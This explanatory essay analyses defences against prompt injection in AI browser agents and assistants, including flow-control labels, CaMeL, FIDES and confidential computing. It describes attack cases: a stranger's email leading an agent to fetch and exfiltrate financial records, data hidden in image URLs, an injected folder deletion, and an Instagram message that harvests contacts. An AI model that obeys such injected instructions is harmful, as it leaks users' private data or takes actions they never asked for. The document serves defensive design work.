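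Under the proposed rule, the assistant that reads a stranger's email could no longer open the bank's site once it had read the inbox, so the financial records there would be safe even if the email fooled the model. The inbox would not be safe, because the stranger's message and the owner's private mail share an origin, and the agent could still reply through the mail site. Trail of Bits demonstrated a similar problem on Instagram, where a malicious direct message got an agent to collect contact names or snippets of other messages. One way to send them to the attacker was through Instagram's own chat, which the proposed rule would leave open.

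The rule would also block many legitimate tasks. Komoroske gives the example of a trip where the flights are in the user's email, the hotel confirmations are in another app, and the calendar is in a third. An agent that had read the flight details in webmail could not then open a calendar on another site. If the user attached everything by hand, the agent could draft an itinerary but not book anything. In a paper for an IEEE security conference, Lee (2026) makes the general point that browser agents need cross-site communication to work, whereas browsers isolate sites to keep untrusted ones away from other sites' data.

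Trail of Bits wants to extend the proven same-origin policy rather than start from scratch, while Komoroske writes that "we've outgrown the same origin model". The evidence supports Trail of Bits on the cause of today's attacks. The browsers leaked data because they gave agents access that the policy denies to web pages, so the leaks don't show that the policy itself is unsafe. But Komoroske better explains why companies keep granting that access: people want help with tasks that involve several sites.

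The two are compatible as practical advice. Trail of Bits also recommends research into systems that track where data came from and who may receive it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want a separate agent for each origin as well as limits on what passes between origins. Google has tried a compromise in Chrome, where Gemini is supposed to reach only the origins related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how the browser decides what is related, or how well that decision holds up against malicious input. Even a correct decision limits only which sites the agent may use, so an agent that needs both the inbox and a hotel's website could still paste the wrong email into the hotel's booking form.

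## Komoroske's alternative: rules that travel with the data

Permissions that cover whole sites can't stop an agent from pasting the wrong email into a hotel's form, so Komoroske wants to attach the rule to the message itself. In his July 2025 essay, he imagines photos that software may analyse on the spot but never transmit, and emails that it may read but not forward. Even a stranger's program could then open them, because the restriction would hold no matter what the program was written to do. He coined the term "contextual flow control" for this approach, though most of its components already existed.

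### The aim: contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is an account of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Cornell Tech, in which information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

In the interview with Every, Komoroske contrasts this with two narrower ideas of privacy. Lawyers ask whether the user signed a consent form, which many people accept without reading. Technologists ask whether the data is end-to-end encrypted, which keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit but doesn't limit what the recipient does with it. As an example, he says he asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and the answer included the starting salary at his company, which he had mentioned six months earlier while working out a signing bonus. He imagines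 the same thing happening to someone who had used the chatbot as a therapist and was showing their boss something on it.

Komoroske describes contextual integrity as the use of data in line with "my interest and intent", which is more individualistic than Nissenbaum's version. An employer who reports wages to the tax office follows the norms of employment, whether or not the employee wants them reported. Somebody would have to decide whether software that enforces contextual integrity should follow the individual's interest and intent or the norms of the context.

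### Labels and how they combine

The enforcement comes from information flow control, a body of theory about fifty years old. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything a program makes from the data inherits the label's restrictions. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes how users can share information with a downloaded program they distrust and still control where the program sends it.

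One label covers secrecy and another covers trustworthiness. Let R(x) be the set of people and services that may read an item x. Let T(x) be 1 if x comes only from sources the owner trusts, and 0 otherwise. If a program makes y from the items x₁ to xₙ, then:

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

T(y) = min(T(x₁), T(x₂), …, T(xₙ))

The symbol ∩ means that only readers who appear in every set remain. The program may send y to a recipient r only if r is in R(y). It may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the request has T = 1.

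Microsoft's *Information Flow Control* gives an example in which Alex's assistant summarises email for Marco, including a message from Priya. If Priya copied Marco on that message, the summary carries the label {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant can send it without asking anyone. If she did not, the label does not include Marco, and the assistant cannot send the summary on its own.

A language model complicates this because any part of its input can affect any part of its output. The safe choice is therefore to give all of its output the combined label of its whole input.

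### Keeping the model out of the decision

One of Komoroske's notes consists of a single sentence, which is also its title, *Don't let LLMs make load-bearing security decisions* (Komoroske, 2025). If a model decided whether a recipient was in R(y), a cleverly written email could cause it to give the wrong answer. An ordinary program that compares an address with a list doesn't process the email's text.

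*Data Flow Control* (2026), a paper from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, describes an agent that reads receipts and records business expenses. US tax law allows a deduction of only 50% for meals, but the agent entered the wrong amount even with the rule in its prompt. Hiding the receipt wouldn't have helped, because the agent had to read every receipt to do its job. A check on the expenses table couldn't catch the mistake, because the table didn't show that the expense was for a meal. DAPLab also found that a second model used to check the first one's work often failed to account for where the data came from.

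Komoroske compares his approach to type checking, in which a compiler refuses to build a program that, for example, tries to add a date to a name. *New laws of physics for software* (Komoroske, 2024) proposes dividing software into isolated modules so that a checker can follow the data between them. A program would "compile" only if none of its data flows broke the user's rules. A model could write the program and keep revising it until the checker accepted it. *Bits and Bobs 4/27/26* (Komoroske, 2026) adds the example of Rust, whose compiler rejects code in which two parts of a program could interfere by using the same memory at once. He says a model can't get such a program to compile, however many times it revises the code. That is true of ordinary Rust, but programmers can mark a passage "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. A system of data rules needs a similar way to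 make exceptions, and much of the difficulty is in deciding who may use it.

Komoroske also thinks this arrangement would give people an easier decision to make about software. He pointed out in September 2025 that code which can run can usually also use the network, so people have to decide whether to let it run at all. If the system could guarantee that no data the code accessed would get out, they would only have to decide whether to let it communicate. In December he imagined a furniture recommender from the retailer Pottery Barn that would use the customer's private Pinterest boards, salary and a photo of their living room. A sensible customer would not upload all that to a shop, but if the shop's code ran in the customer's own data store, with no network connection, the customer could see the recommendations and the shop would learn nothing.

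### The stranger's email again

Suppose the owner's financial records have the reader set {owner, accountant}, and the stranger's email has the reader set {owner, stranger} and T = 0. The owner asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail. The model reads the email, follows the instructions injected in it and requests the financial records. The program can fetch them, because nothing has left the system yet.

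The model's input now includes both items, so its output has the reader set {owner}. If the model tries to send the records to the stranger, the checker blocks the message because the stranger isn't in the set. Rewording or encoding the records doesn't help, because the label depends on the model's input, not on what its output looks like. Hiding an account number in the address of a cat picture also fails, provided the checker treats a web request as a send. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

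If the email had asked the assistant to delete a folder, the secrecy rule would have allowed the deletion, since it sends nothing to anyone. The trust rule would have blocked it because the request depends on text with T = 0.

The assistant can still show the owner a summary of everything it read. It can also draft a reply to the stranger in a separate run given only the stranger's email, and the owner can approve the draft by pressing send. So the assistant keeps access to private data, strangers' messages and the network, but the rules limit how it can combine them. The Rule of Two would not allow it all three without supervision.

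The rules also block some harmless requests. The assistant can't send its summary to the accountant, who may read the records but not the stranger's email. If the calendar is private, the assistant also can't tell the stranger that the owner is free on Tuesday, unless something lifts the restriction.

### What happened when researchers built it

The best-known test of this approach is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads emails and web pages but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules before every tool call. Because the first model never receives the stranger's email, the email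 can't add a step to the program.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss in exchange for a guarantee. But a plan written before the email is read works badly when the right next step depends on what the email says, which is common in real correspondence.

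Microsoft's FIDES lets one main model plan as it works, but can store untrusted text where that model doesn't see it. A second, isolated model might read a message and give the main model only a yes-or-no answer about it. On AgentDojo, this widened the range of tasks the agent could complete securely. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for programmers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. The feature labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and applies the rules before a sensitive tool runs. Other researchers have since built an agent that considers the rules when it plans. On AgentDojo and a second benchmark, WASP, it worked with more autonomy than earlier designs and completed as many tasks.

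These results are good evidence that rules outside the model can block attacks without making an agent useless. They are weaker evidence for Komoroske's larger plan, because researchers can write rules for a benchmark's known set of tasks and tools, whereas a household's data is much less tidy.

### Labels that spread, and who may remove them

After a busy morning, an assistant may have read so many private and untrusted items that it can't send anything to anyone. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) calls this "taint explosion" and proposes measuring how strongly each passage of the input affects the output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024) had already proposed passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Both make labels less restrictive, but they make security depend on an estimate of what influenced the model. If the estimate misses an influence, the data can leave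 with a label that is too permissive. CaMeL avoids some of the problem by keeping values separate, so that reading one email doesn't restrict everything the assistant does later.

Someone also has to be able to lift a restriction on purpose, which specialists call declassification. Otherwise, the owner could never share a calendar slot. Myers and Liskov's model lets users release information without a central authority. If the system asked the owner every time, the owner would again end up approving requests without reading them, so the system in *RTBAS* (2025) runs a tool call automatically when it can establish that the call is safe, and asks the user only about the rest.

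Komoroske would infer many of these decisions from what people already do. A person who presses send in a chat has agreed to show that message to the other members, and the system could record this as an explicit permission. This is sensible when an action has an obvious meaning, but pressing send on a long email that an assistant wrote is less clear, because the owner may not have noticed a bank balance in the fourth paragraph.

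Komoroske doesn't want users to hold their own rules because a mistake could be catastrophic, which is also why he thinks most people shouldn't hold the keys to their own cryptocurrency. He expects people to agree on a lot once the rules are specific enough, at least outside politics. That would make shared default rules possible, but whoever maintained them would have considerable power over everyone's data, which is the kind of power he set out to reduce.

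Reader sets can't express everything Nissenbaum means by context, either. When ChatGPT brought up the salary figure, only Komoroske saw it, and any reader set would have included him. To catch that case, the label would have to record the purpose of the original conversation, and the system would have to recognise that the new one had a different purpose. A language model is the obvious tool for recognising purposes, but the protection would then depend on a model's decision again.

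Rules that travel with the data also don't fully protect users from false information. In *Bits and Bobs 10/13/25*, Komoroske (2025) acknowledges that an injected instruction could produce a very convincing advertisement that tricks the user even if the system isn't tricked. CaMeL has the same limit because a hostile email can still make it summarise the message wrongly. Even if a label warns that a bank's phone number came from an untrusted page, the user can still call it.

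### Rewriting the software

Komoroske believes that labels have to be there from the start. In *Bits and Bobs 1/22/25* (Komoroske, 2025), a set of notes he posted in December 2025 despite the date in the title, he says that data flow analysis was impractical before because it required new software, since nobody can see which input led to which output in existing programs. He thinks AI has removed this obstacle by making software trivial to write.

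Earlier attempts to add labels to the web support part of this. Netscape dropped data tainting in the 1990s. *Confinement with Origin Web Labels* (COWL), a later proposal from the W3C, the web's main standards body, would have attached labels to data that restricted where a script could send the data after reading it. No major browser adopted it.

CaMeL and FIDES treat the mail service as a tool, labeling what comes out and checking what goes in, so nobody has to rewrite it. They can't follow data inside the service, so their tracking is less detailed than Komoroske wants, but they are a much easier change to make. Code that is easy to write also doesn't solve the problem of getting millions of people to move their data.

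### Trusting a computer that someone else runs

An assistant on the owner's laptop could enforce all these rules without special hardware. Komoroske also wants them to hold in the cloud and between different people's systems, where a label on a photo is useless if the receiving server doesn't enforce it. Komoroske calls data flow analysis "the only structural approach to prompt injection", but says it must be verifiable across computers that different parties run. That requirement goes well beyond what CaMeL and FIDES attempt.

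He relies on confidential computing, which the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines as protecting data in use by processing it in a hardware-based, attested environment. Ordinarily, a cloud provider's engineers could look into the memory of a customer's running virtual machine, but a processor with confidential computing keeps that memory encrypted. In *Confidential computing is a quiet revolution*, Komoroske (2024) says this reduces performance by only 1–2% and compares the protected machine to an embassy, sovereign territory inside another country. He adds that the guarantee is "not absolute".

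Encryption alone doesn't show the owner what software is inside. The owner can check this through remote attestation. The processor computes a hash of the software that the machine starts with (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes) and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The owner's device then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

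Komoroske's "open attested runtime" is an open-source program that runs other people's code in such a machine and enforces the data rules. Anyone with the skill can read its source and check that a server is running an unmodified copy, but most people never will. In the interview with Every, he describes a user who asks a technical friend, Sarah, whether a system is safe. Sarah has read a post by someone who relied on someone else's audit of the code. Most people trust browsers in a similar way, but this fails if everyone assumes that somebody else did the audit.

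The hash is useful only if people can connect it to the source code. In *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, the speaker argued that attestation is worthless without reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the same source and get exactly the same program. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking the evidence also requires cryptographic code specific to each kind of hardware, which adds maintenance work and more software that the checker has to trust. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard attestation for these virtual machines covers only what was there at startup, so it misses later changes.

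Even perfect attestation would show only which program is running. The signature would be just as valid if the program had a bug or its rules allowed a company to read everyone's mail.

The hardware can fail too. In the interview, Komoroske said that even someone with physical access to the machine couldn't look inside. Three months later, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected environments on current Intel and AMD server chips. The attack required physical access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security practitioner's blog, reports that the list of vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation infrastructure doesn't work at scale.

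The same blogger still supports the technology, arguing in Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* that attacks show there is now a boundary worth testing and improving. The blogger cites the messaging app Signal, which has used attestation since 2017 to help people find their contacts privately. The argument is fair if the alternative is trusting the cloud company, but it doesn't justify the "mathematical proof" Komoroske promised in his essay, because that proof depends on a chip's secret staying hidden.

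### From a fuzzy idea to the secure fabric

When his interviewer asked about contextual flow control in July 2025, Komoroske said it was "still very fuzzy" and that he didn't want to go into much depth. In an essay that month, he wrote that the ingredients would work if someone combined them "in just the right way", but he didn't explain how. The checker was the clearest part because he had described it in a 2024 note. He had said much less about who would write the rules and how people would lift them. In October 2025, he still called contextual integrity "impossible to operationalize" with existing technology.

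By February 2026, Komoroske was writing about a "secure fabric", a place for a person's data where AI could work on all of it but the data could flow only where it was supposed to. He wrote that people could leave their data in existing services at first, bring it into the fabric to use it and then put it back. They could also connect their fabric to other people's. He was describing something he wanted, and he called it "the missing link" for making agents like OpenClaw safe.

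In April, Komoroske asked what the "microkernel" of networked software would look like, meaning a small trusted core that contains the damage when other parts fail. He also wrote that agents more often cause trouble by being naive than by falling for an attack. Flow rules would help with some of that trouble, since they apply whether or not anyone has tricked the agent. In *Bits and Bobs 6/1/26* (Komoroske, 2026), he quoted a paper, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component. He also wrote that conditions were ripe for a new consumer platform built around AI "to emerge", so he evidently didn't think one had yet.

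Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarises programmers' work, lists changes to Common Tools' "labs" repository up to April 2026, including work on storage, debugging and synchronising data between separate "spaces". An automated summary is weak evidence, and this one shows only that the project is active, not that the company has a working system of data rules. Komoroske's descriptions of the fabric lack the published design and benchmark results that CaMeL and FIDES provide.
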